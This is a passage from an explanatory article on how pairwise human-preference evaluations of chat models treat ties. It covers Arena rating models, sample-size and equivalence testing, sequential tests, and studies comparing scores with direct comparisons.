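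Arena also uses "tie" for two models whose ranks it cannot separate. It reports the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty of all the ratings, and two models are tied if those ranges overlap. They can be tied in this sense even if no visitor has ever voted a tie between them.

### What changes with a third model

For two models, the Davidson model gives the same strengths as dropping the ties. Its single tie parameter can fit the one tie rate exactly, so it accounts for all 35 ties and the strengths depend only on the decisive votes. In a ranking of many models, one parameter has to fit the tie rates of every pair, and where it can't, the ties also affect the strengths.

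Suppose voters also compare a third model, C, with B 100 times, and C wins 20, loses 10 and ties 70. They never compare A with C. The votes between A and B stay the same, and both pairs share the threshold or tie parameter.

| Treatment | A's lead over B | C's lead over B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 82 | 120 | C |
| Half a win each | 53 | 35 | A |
| Rao–Kupper, one threshold | 83 | 44 | A |
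| Davidson, one tie parameter | 113 | 75 | A |

C ranks first only if the evaluator drops the ties, because it wins two decisive votes for each one it loses. When each tie counts as half a win, C scores 55 and A scores 57.5, because so few of C's votes are decisive.

The Davidson model ranks A first because it fits the strengths so that each model's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties match the observed total. When every model has faced the same opponents equally often, this produces the same ranking as counting each tie as half a win, although the gaps between the models' strengths differ.

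A's lead over B has also grown from 82 to 113 points, although no vote between them has changed. C's many ties raised the shared tie parameter from 1.11 to 2.29, so the model now predicts ties in 52% of the votes between A and B, although visitors called a tie in only 35%. With fewer decisive votes, A needs a larger advantage in strength to reach a score of 57.5. For C and B, the model predicts 53% ties, but the actual share was 70%.

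The same kind of misfit appears in Chatbot Arena's data, where standard models of ties leave prediction errors of about 10–20%. The arena collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year. One remedy is to let the Rao–Kupper threshold differ from pair to pair, but 150 models make 11,175 pairs, far too many to estimate a separate threshold for each, and some pairs rarely meet. Instead, each model can have a few numbers, from which the threshold for any pair is calculated. In the simplest case, each model has one number, and a pair's threshold is the sum of its two models' numbers. C would then have a high number, because visitors often vote for a tie when C is one of the two models.

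A better fit to the tie rates doesn't establish which chat model should rank first. If each pair in the example has its own Rao–Kupper threshold, A leads B by 60 points and C leads B by 70, so C comes first again. If each pair has its own Davidson parameter, the leads are 82 for A and 120 for C, the same as when ties are dropped. The more freely a statistical model lets tie rates vary between pairs, the less its strength estimates depend on ties. To choose among these treatments, an evaluator has to decide how far a tie is evidence of equal strength, which the ranking calculation alone cannot establish.

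### Whether the order survives many ties

One simulation, which used no human votes, suggests that a ranking can stay roughly in order even if half of all outcomes are ties. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared the outputs of five systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. They picked the winner of each comparison using chrF, an automatic score that measures how many short strings of characters a text shares with a reference. They then turned outcomes into ties at random, raising the probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and ran 1,000 trials at each step. To rank the systems, they counted each tie as half a win and fitted the Bradley–Terry model. This ranking kept a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score when up to 50% of outcomes were ties.

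With only five systems, a ranking can score 0.8 and still contain visible mistakes. If the figure is Spearman's rank correlation, which Levtsov and Ustalov use elsewhere in the paper, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9. Two such swaps lower it to 0.8, for example if the first and second systems trade places and so do the third and fourth. Many people read a leaderboard only to see which model is first, so putting the wrong one there could be a serious error.

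The simulation is also kind to half wins, because random ties affect every pair at the same rate. If a share t of outcomes become ties, a system that used to win a share s of its comparisons now scores

(1 − t) × s + t/2

A system with a higher s still has a higher score, so these ties don't favour any system, though they shrink the gaps between scores and make the order noisier. In human votes, ties can be spread much less evenly across models. In the three-model example, A and C swapped places because visitors tied C with B twice as often as they tied A with B. A model can also get more ties because it faces a similar opponent, as Aya did.

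Levtsov and Ustalov add that the result depends on how close the systems are and on the number of comparisons. In another test, they rounded the outputs of nine systems that detect toxic comments to yes or no, which made 88% of comparisons ties. They concluded that with so many ties, the Bradley–Terry model barely separates the systems and needs many more comparisons to produce a stable ranking.

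### How CoArena counts ties

The half-win rule is still common in newer arenas. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer. Two agents do the same task on separate desktops, and a rater who doesn't know which agent is which watches recordings of both. The rater can choose a side, declare a tie, declare both unacceptable, or abstain. An arena tool from NVIDIA offers similar options, with two strengths of preference for each side.

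In CoArena a tie counts as half a win for each agent. CoArena records "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it is a judgement of quality, but counts it as a tie in the rating because it favours neither agent. An abstention doesn't enter the rating. The rater gives a reason, and the comparison goes back into the queue for someone else.

When several people rate the same comparison, an agent wins only if it gets more votes than the other agent and also more than the ties and "both unacceptable" votes combined. If one of three raters prefers one agent, another calls a tie and the third finds both unacceptable, the comparison counts as a tie. This rule can also turn disagreement into a tie. If each agent gets one vote and the third rater calls a tie, the result is a tie even though two of the three raters had a clear preference.

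Kovuru and Jannu illustrate the method with 211 invented votes among five agents, of which 29 (14%) are ties. When each tie counts as half a win for each agent, the best agent is rated 1140 and the worst 877, a gap of 263 points. Refitting without the ties widens the gap to about 308 points and leaves the order unchanged. Ties can therefore change a gap by about 45 points even when their share is less than half that in Chatbot Arena.

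They call counting a tie as half a win for each model the standard approximation, and consider a separate tie parameter appropriate when ties are frequent enough to estimate it. Chatbot Arena, with its millions of votes, easily meets that condition. Half wins have the advantage there of being simple and requiring no assumption about why people tie. But they shrink the gaps between models' scores, and a chance of winning calculated from those gaps includes half of every tie.

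### What the ratings leave out

"Both bad" votes are difficult to fit into any of these calculations. FastChat, the arena's first public ranking code, counted them as ties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry built from the votes released in 2025, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or "both bad" as 0. If 20 of the 35 ties between A and B were "both bad", scoring each model separately this way would lower A's average from 0.575 to 0.475 and B's from 0.425 to 0.325. The lower averages reflect some of the failures that are hidden when "both bad" counts as half a win, but a 0 can then mean either that the other response was better or that both were bad.

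Like any win rate, these ratings don't show whether the responses were acceptable, however ties are treated. Under each of the four treatments, A's lead over B would be the same whether all 35 ties were between two excellent responses or two useless ones.

Counting "both bad" votes separately gives a lower limit on each model's failure rate. If 20 of 100 votes are "both bad", visitors rejected at least 20% of each model's responses. The upper limit is unknown because the other 80 votes don't show whether the preferred response was good enough to use.

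## What a tie says about two models, and how many votes a comparison needs

Two analyses of arena votes disagree about whether a tie is evidence that two models are about equally strong. Tang and colleagues found that ties depend on the prompt and hardly at all on how close the models' ratings are, while Lee found that ties are more common between closely matched models.

### Predicting votes with and without ties

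In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether ties help predict other votes. They used three sets of Chatbot Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each set were ties.

Tang and colleagues went through the votes in the order in which visitors cast them. Before each vote, a rating system predicted the outcome from the two models' current ratings. It predicted a tie if the models' chances of winning were close enough, and otherwise a win for the higher-rated model. Tang and colleagues then updated both ratings with the actual outcome.

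Skipping the rating updates after ties, rather than making every update, raised accuracy by a relative 3.0% on average for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a chess system that tracks how uncertain each rating is) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (a system built to match video game players). Both versions still had to predict the ties. In absolute terms, accuracy for Bradley–Terry on the search models rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

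Skipping ties also means making fewer updates, which might by itself give steadier ratings. As a control, Tang and colleagues skipped the same number of updates at random. This changed average accuracy by 0.1% or less, so the gain came from skipping ties in particular. The gain also did not require predicting ties badly. They varied how close the two models' chances of winning had to be to count as a predicted tie, and the version without tie updates gave the better combination of accuracy on ties and accuracy on wins and losses throughout.

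The result is good evidence against the usual way of updating ratings after a tie, but weaker evidence that ties carry no information about strength. The usual update may move the two ratings too far towards each other. The differences between rating systems fit this explanation. Elo, which has the simplest update, gained most from ignoring ties, and TrueSkill, which treats a tie as a difference in performance too small to matter, gained least. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo gained most because it does not model uncertainty. They did not try a smaller update after ties, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

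### Which votes end in a tie

To find out what ties depend on, Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the votes on text models and had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. If visitors call a tie on 35% of other prompts, they call one on about 48% of the easiest. Tang and colleagues think that nearly any model can answer a very easy prompt, and that a very objective one leads both models to the same answer.

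The most subjective prompts produced fewer ties, and no other rating made a significant difference. Ties were not significantly more common on the hardest prompts, where both models might be expected to fail. These results depend on a language model's ratings of the prompts, which Tang and colleagues do not report checking against people's ratings. The difficulty and subjectivity ratings probably overlap, since a question about the capital of France is both easy and objective. The ratios therefore do not show how much each matters by itself.

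Across all 106,000 votes, ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the widest tenth of gaps, where they were 4–11% less likely. Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly do not indicate equal ability.

However, the standard tie models would also predict a weak relationship unless the score gaps were large. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that in both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, a tie becomes more likely as the two scores converge, but the increase is slow. The table uses the parameters fitted earlier to 40 wins, 25 losses and 35 ties.

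| Gap in Elo points | Ties predicted by Rao–Kupper | Ties predicted by Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 100 | 33% | 35% |
| 200 | 27% | 32% |
| 400 | 13% | 24% |

If most of the votes were between chat models within 100 points of each other, closeness would barely predict ties even if one of these statistical models were exactly right. Tang and colleagues sort the gaps by percentile, so we can't tell how many points the gaps covered.

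### Why pairs of models show the opposite

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculated the tie rate and preference margin for each pair of models with at least 200 decisive judgements. The preference margin is how far a model's share of decisive judgements lies from one half. The correlation between the two was −0.575, so closer pairs tended to have higher tie rates. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of 0.10 or less, where the stronger model wins at most 60% of decisive judgements.

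These figures come from few pairs. Lee's main analysis has 34 that meet the same condition, and with that many, a correlation of −0.575 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to −0.8.

The tie rates are also low by the standards of arena data. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training models with tied preferences, reports 29.4% ties in an early release of Chatbot Arena conversations. One possible reason is that Lee's pairs were often unevenly matched. At the median margin of 0.321, the stronger model won 82% of decisive judgements, a gap of about 265 Elo points. Another possible reason is that the tie count left out "both bad" votes.

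Lopsided pairs may also explain much of the conflict with Tang and colleagues. The standard tie models predict a clear fall in ties over such a wide range of strengths. If equal models tie 21% of the time, Rao–Kupper predicts about 14% at Lee's median margin and Davidson about 17%. Lee points out that comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so requiring 200 decisive judgements selects for those comparisons. Tang and colleagues included every vote, and most of those votes may have been between models closer in strength.

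The two studies also measure closeness differently. Tang and colleagues used ratings, which summarise each model's results against all its opponents, whereas Lee used the results between the two models. Two models with equal ratings can still have a clear winner when visitors compare them directly. Using ratings will therefore count some lopsided pairs as close, which weakens any relationship between closeness and ties.

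Averaging over hundreds of votes also matters because it cancels out most of the differences between prompts. If close pairs tie 36% of the time and other pairs 33%, the correlation across pairs could be strong with enough votes per pair, even though knowing that a pair is close would help little in predicting whether the next vote will be a tie. But averaging cannot explain why Lee's tie rate nearly doubled among close pairs, because a difference that large would also be visible in single votes.

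Neither paper tests these explanations. A direct test would be to predict individual votes from both the prompt's difficulty and the margin between the two models, measured on other votes.

Ties may also reflect how similar the responses are. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (November 2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, 43% between different sizes of one generation and 35% between unrelated models. Related models are often close in strength, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Among pairs with similar score gaps, different sizes always tied more often than unrelated models, and different versions did so in three of four score-gap bands. Pairs whose responses were worded more alike also tied more often, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43.

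Similar responses could explain both earlier results. Very easy and very objective prompts leave models little room to answer differently, and related models tend to write alike and to be close in strength. Bakshi and colleagues did not test whether similar responses explain the extra ties on easy prompts, so this is an inference.

Their study also shows that visitors can clearly prefer one model even when ties are frequent. When visitors chose between related models, they favoured the stronger one more often than its rating would suggest. The larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between it and the smaller one, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. A developer could therefore see many ties between a new version and an old one and still have a real improvement.

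### How many votes detect a difference

After collecting the votes, an evaluator usually tests whether the stronger model's share of decisive judgements differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. At the 5% significance level, the test wrongly finds a difference between equal models 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it finds a difference when one exists.

Lee gives the usual approximation for the number of decisive judgements, n, where δ is the preference margin and the two z values come from the normal distribution:

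n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / (4δ²)

For a 5% significance level and 90% power, the z values are 1.96 and 1.28, so

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements. The last column of the table divides n by 0.65 because, if visitors call a tie on 35% of votes, 65% are decisive.

| Stronger model's share of decisive judgements | Margin δ | Decisive judgements needed | Votes needed if 35% are ties |
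|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 101 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 405 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 1,125 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 1,618 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 10,115 |

By this rule, a study the size of the Tülu evaluation could reliably detect only large differences. Its 332 instructions gave about 222 decisive judgements between Tülu 65B and ChatGPT. That is enough for 90% power only if one model wins at least 61% of them.

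Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 6 of the 34 well-sampled arena pairs (17.6%). With so few pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. The median margin among the six was 0.072, which takes about 500 decisive judgements to detect. The median margin across all 34 pairs takes only 26, but many of those pairs are models that any developer could easily tell apart.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements, and the example of 731 judgements comes from a pilot in which one model won 56% of 50. But a pilot that small has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be 70%, which needs only 66 judgements, or 50%, which would mean there is no difference to find. A safer plan is to choose the smallest difference that would change a decision and collect enough votes to detect it. The pilot can still give a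 useful estimate of the tie rate.

The rule also assumes that votes are independent, which is more realistic for thousands of arena visitors than for a small panel of raters with the same tastes. For a true share of 55%, Lee calculates that a correlation of 0.0001 between all the votes raises the number of votes needed from 1,051 to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough because their shared error never averages out, and the remedy is to recruit more varied raters.

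A narrower choice of prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. Lee compared the same pairs of models in the arena and on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, and found that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the arena. However, a margin measured on selected prompts may not hold for the prompts that users write.

### Whether counting ties differently changes the number

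Lee's main analysis drops ties, and an appendix repeats it with ties included. The margin at the tenth percentile fell from 0.133 with ties dropped to 0.105 with each tie counted as half a win, and to 0.093 with each tie counted against the model listed first. Lee's estimate of the number of judgements needed rose from 186 to 300 and 385, respectively. The rule above gives lower figures of 149, 239 and 304, but they rise in nearly the same proportions. Lee concludes that other ways of counting ties do not make small differences easier to detect.

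That conclusion is right, but the increase for half wins is misleading. Suppose again that a model wins 56% of decisive judgements and 35% of votes are ties. Counting ties as half wins reduces the margin from 0.06 to 0.039, and the rule then gives 1,729 votes instead of 1,125. But the rule is meant for votes that are all wins or losses, and votes that include halves vary less. With the correct variance, the requirement is still about 1,125 votes. Half wins therefore shrink the reported margin without increasing the number of votes needed. Ties add to the cost because the evaluator pays for votes that favour neither model.

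### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 decisive judgements on two models whose true split is 56% to 44%. The test has only about 22% power, so nearly four in five such studies would find no significant difference. It would be a mistake to report the models as equal based on such a small study.

To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero, and the evaluator must use the data to reject this in both directions. At the 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the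 equivalence margin.

An equivalence margin needs a justification. For translation scores out of 100, that paper used a margin of 3 points because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between raters.

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on watermarking text, applied the procedure to human preferences. The aim was to show that people had no preference between responses that a language model wrote with and without a hidden watermark. Three raters judged each of 6,000 pairs, and 79% of the pairs were ties. The equivalence margin was a difference of 5 percentage points between the share of all pairs won by watermarked responses and the share won by unwatermarked ones.

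In Arabic, watermarked responses won 201 of 1,000 pairs and plain ones won 181. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.33), but the equivalence test did not establish equivalence either (p = 0.062), because the confidence interval extended to 5.2 points. So 1,000 pairs were too few to show either a difference or equivalence.

The Chinese responses passed the equivalence test easily, with 84 wins for watermarked responses and 74 for plain ones. But excluding ties, the Chinese split was slightly more uneven than the Arabic one, at 53.2% against 52.6%. The Chinese responses passed because 84% of their pairs were ties, compared with 62% in Arabic, and each tie brings the difference over all pairs closer to zero.

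*TextSeal* counts ties as direct evidence that raters could not tell the responses apart. That is reasonable for many ties, but they also include 1,157 pairs that raters called "both bad" and 706 on which the three raters gave three different answers, and neither result shows that the responses were alike. Before running an equivalence test, an evaluator should decide which answers count as ties and whether the equivalence margin applies to all votes or only to decisive ones.

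Showing that two models are equivalent takes at least as many votes as finding a difference of the same size. An evaluator who wants 90% power to show that a model's share of decisive judgements lies between 45% and 55% needs about 1,080 decisive judgements if the true share is exactly 50%. If the true share is 53%, the evaluator needs about 5,350, because the data have to distinguish 53% from 55%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which plans equivalence tests for benchmark accuracy, notes that the required sample size grows without limit as the true difference approaches the equivalence margin.

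### Checking the result while votes come in

All these sample sizes assume that the evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance and tests once. Many people instead check the result as votes arrive and stop once it is significant. With an ordinary test, this produces false winners much more than 5% of the time, because every check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference.

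*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential test that lets the evaluator check the result after every vote. The test keeps two running totals, one for the evidence that model A is better and one for model B. Both start at 1. With one choice of settings and randomly chosen prompts, a win for A multiplies A's total by 1.12 and B's by 0.88, and a win for B does the reverse. The evaluator stops when either total reaches 20 and declares that model the winner.

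The test works because a model's total does not grow on average unless that model is better. A total that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The probability of declaring the worse model the winner is therefore at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when each tie counts as one half. In the example, a tie multiplies both totals by 1, so it uses up a vote and leaves the evidence unchanged. Ties can also slow the test indirectly, because the multipliers depend on the average result so far. Ties bring that average closer to one half, so later votes change the totals less.

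Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 limits the risk of declaring a winner between two exactly equal models to 5%. The test may never stop for such models, so an evaluator also needs to set a maximum number of votes. If the test reaches that maximum without a winner, the comparison is undecided. Showing that the models are practically equal requires an equivalence test.

The sequential test can need fewer votes than the fixed test when the models differ. With a threshold of 40 and a true share of 56%, it would need about 510 decisive judgements on average if the evaluator knew the best multipliers in advance, compared with 731 for the fixed test. In practice, the evaluator has to learn the multipliers during the test, and some runs would take much longer than the average.

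Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to save votes by having a language model choose prompts likely to produce a clear preference. On LMArena's 2025 votes, the chosen prompts needed fewer votes than random prompts in 57% of trials, with a reported uncertainty of 7 points, so the benefit for comparing a single pair of models is unclear. The method helped more with ranking 46 models, which took 9.7% of the available votes instead of 13.4%. The resulting ranking agreed with 61.0% of human preferences, close to the 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking based on every vote.

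They also compared ten models using a smaller set of human votes, about 78 per pair. Only 22 of the 45 pairs showed a significant difference, although a ranking has to order all ten models. Their ranking disagreed with the majority of votes on 10 pairs, and in 9 of those the difference between the two models was not significant.

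## Rating and comparing the same responses

Evaluators can infer a preference between two responses from their scores. A response with a 6 beats one with a 5, and two 5s make a tie. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that preferences inferred this way disagree with raters' direct comparisons about 60% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't choose between the two formats on cost alone.

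The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model of the time. Both responses in a pair answered the same instruction. Crowd workers scored each response from 1 to 7 without seeing the other one. Other workers saw both and chose the first, the second or "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Four people judged each item in each format, and the published table combines the answers of three.

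| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Response 1 scores higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Response 2 scores higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

The formats agree on 13.3% + 13.1% + 14.2% = 40.6% of pairs and disagree on the other 59.4%, the headline figure. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but that is the figure for GPT-3.5.) In most of these disagreements, one format gives a tie and the other a winner, which happens in 45.0% of all pairs. Only 14.2% of all pairs are reversals, where the scores favour one response and the comparison favours the other. When both formats give a winner, it is the same one 66% of the time.

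Agreement is still low. Given the totals, two unrelated sets of results would match on 33% of pairs, so kappa is about 0.11.

### How much of the disagreement is rater noise

Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the format, but 13 of the 26 workers gave scores and the other 13 made comparisons, so differences between the two groups could also explain some of it. Zhao and colleagues, in their study of paintings, cite the result as a case of the same raters contradicting themselves, which the study could not show because no worker did both tasks. To isolate the effect of the format, an evaluator needs to know how often two groups disagree when both do the same task.

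Bansal and colleagues did not run that test, but they ran a similar check within the comparison format, testing a fourth rater's answer against the majority of the other three. Tie-discounted accuracy was 62.7%. By the same measure, agreement between the formats works out to 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). So one group's scores matched another group's comparisons about as well as one rater's comparisons matched the majority of three others.

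Combining three raters removes some noise, so two panels of three should agree more than a single rater and a panel do. A simple model suggests how much more. Suppose each rater calls a tie 31% of the time and otherwise picks the better response 76% of the time. A single rater then agrees with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, as in the study. Two panels of three that both make comparisons would give the same answer on 44% of pairs, and when both name a winner, they would name the same one 71% of the time. The study's figures across formats were 40.6% and 66%, with standard errors of about 2 and 3 percentage points. Under other simple assumptions about how raters disagree, two panels would give the same answer on 43% to 48% of pairs. So most of the 59.4% disagreement would probably have appeared even if both groups had made comparisons.

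Scores were also noisy. A fourth rater's score differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average, and the gap between two responses' scores was often not much larger. Among pairs where one response scored higher, the gap averaged 1.58 points when raters also preferred that response in the direct comparison and 1.28 when they preferred the other one.

Bansal and colleagues tried to show that the result did not depend on who did the rating. They recalculated the inconsistency with different sets of three raters and found a standard deviation of 1.6%. But each item had only four raters per format, so any two sets of three share at least two people. The small variation is therefore weak evidence of what a new group of raters would have done.

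Later studies also found a lot of noise in comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chat responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. This rose to 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and fell to 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether preferences stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. On complex tasks, human preferences changed for about a third of pairs. The responses in their harder set all came from one model, as in the 2023 study, so differences in quality are small and hard to judge consistently.

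Format may still have a real effect, and one example in the 2023 paper is hard to explain as noise. The instruction asked for a question with a blank in it, and neither response had one. Raters who scored the responses cared about the rules, and gave the first response 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three raters who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of these called the first "kind of boring". When both responses fail to follow the instructions, a rater who has to choose may judge them on some other quality.

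One example cannot establish a general pattern, though, and this one goes against the paper's abstract, which says that raters scored denser responses higher and favoured accuracy when comparing. Here, the raters who compared the responses favoured the denser one, and those who scored them marked it down.

Bansal and colleagues also had people score two responses side by side. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the separate scores on 58% of pairs, nearly the same rate as before. Bansal and colleagues conclude that seeing both responses changes what raters attend to. They may be right, but they did not have a new group repeat the separate scoring as a control. If two rounds of separate scoring also disagreed on 58% of pairs, seeing the responses together would not explain any of the disagreement.

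### Ties that no rater chose

A tie inferred from equal scores is not a judgement that neither response is better, and its frequency depends on the arithmetic.

Bansal and colleagues averaged three scores and rounded the result to a whole number when they analyzed rater agreement. If they did the same for the table, some ties come from the rounding. For example, a response with scores of 5, 6 and 6 averages 5.67, and one with 6, 6 and 7 averages 6.33. Both round to 6, so they tie. But a response with scores of 5, 5 and 6 averages 5.33, which rounds to 5, so it loses to the response with 5, 6 and 6, although the gap is half as large. Scores near the top of the scale also produce ties. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and raters gave many of them a 7, which leaves no room for a better response to score higher.

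As the table shows, ties inferred from equal scores hardly predicted which pairs raters would call a tie. Raters chose "equal" for 33% of the pairs with equal scores and for 30% of the pairs with unequal scores. With 500 pairs, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs for the same study. Its comparison prompt offered only two answers, with no option for a tie. Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison twice, once with the responses in each order, and recorded "equal" if the verdict changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. Such a tie may mean that the responses were close, or that GPT-3.5 favours whichever response comes first.

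*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) inferred ties from individual raters' scores in SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts and crowd workers scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers averaged each person's four scores for a summary and called a tie when two summaries had the same average. This produced ties in 14.7% of 8,000 judgements (15.9% for experts and 13.9% for crowd workers). The raters never had a tie option, so the similar rates show only that both groups gave two summaries the same average about equally often. The researchers instead take them as a sign that both groups understood the tie option in the same way.

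*BayesJudge* also proves that forced choices can't reveal how many ties raters would have called, just as they can't reveal how many raters find both accept and reject reasonable. Scores don't reveal the tie rate either, so an evaluator who wants to know it has to let raters choose a tie.

### When the same raters use both formats

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating the 2023 experiment on chat responses. Raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred and how strongly. They had to prefer one unless neither was valid, a rule the researchers hoped would stop them from staying neutral.

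The data set still contains ties. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded to a whole number. If two raters slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second, the average rounded to zero. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs. Like some of the ties in CoArena, these ties reflect disagreement between raters rather than equal quality.

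The two formats matched much better than in 2023. Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The published percentages also allow a comparison with the earlier table:

| | Different raters in each format (2023) | Same raters in both formats (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in both formats | 41.5% | 66% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 15% |
| Equal scores, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 12% |
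| Unequal scores, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 7% |

In about 20% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, compared with 45% in 2023. This time, equal scores also helped predict tied preferences. The preference was a tie in 54.5% of cases with equal scores and about 10% of cases with unequal scores.

The true effect of format probably lies between the two studies. The 2023 design overstates the disagreement because it compares different people. The 2024 design is likely to understate it because raters stated a preference just after scoring the same two responses, and someone who has just given a 4 and a 3 will hesitate to prefer the response they scored 3. The researchers also left out the most discordant preferences for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which raters still differed widely. On the raw preferences, a kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements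 was only 0.489.

Despite these advantages, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores had a consistent preference for one response. With only five levels, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. An evaluator comparing two good models will lose information by relying on such a scale.

Two more recent studies had the same people use both formats, but neither concerned chat. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to judge the same translations in three ways, with the same three translators on each item. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or just said which of two was better.

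Comparing two translations without marking errors barely improved agreement between annotators. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Marking errors with the translations side by side raised it more, to 0.251 and 0.359 respectively. The advantage therefore came mostly from seeing both translations while looking for errors.

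Separate judgements may be noisy because raters mark the same error inconsistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it consistently about 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and about 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. If two responses about gym shoes both recommended the freezer, a rater who saw them separately might penalise one and overlook the mistake in the other. The scores would then show a difference in factuality that doesn't exist.

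Song and colleagues found that all three formats gave stable rankings of whole systems. They estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it doesn't record what was wrong.

Comparisons had a clearer advantage in Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, where the same experts scored and compared the same works. To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of 50 paintings and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Each comparison ranking used 612 judgements and each score ranking only 50, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised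 the numbers. Scores were still needed to judge how good a painting was.

### Whether the format changes which model wins

Noise in single judgements matters less if it averages out over hundreds of prompts. A format that systematically favours one kind of model would be a bigger problem. In the Tülu study, for example, acceptability labels and preferences ranked two models in opposite orders. Bansal and colleagues looked for such an effect.

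They had GPT-3.5 score and compare thousands of Alpaca responses, then trained one reward model (a model that predicts such judgements) on the scores and another on the comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. Alpaca itself stayed the same, so only the method of choosing its responses differed. Crowd workers compared the chosen responses with those of OpenAI's DaVinci-003, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives the gain in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca response.

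| How the reward model learned | Gain when people compared responses | Gain when people scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| From scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| From comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The system that learned from comparisons is 5.9 points ahead when evaluators compare responses, but 0.7 points behind when they score them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the system trained on feedback in the same format.

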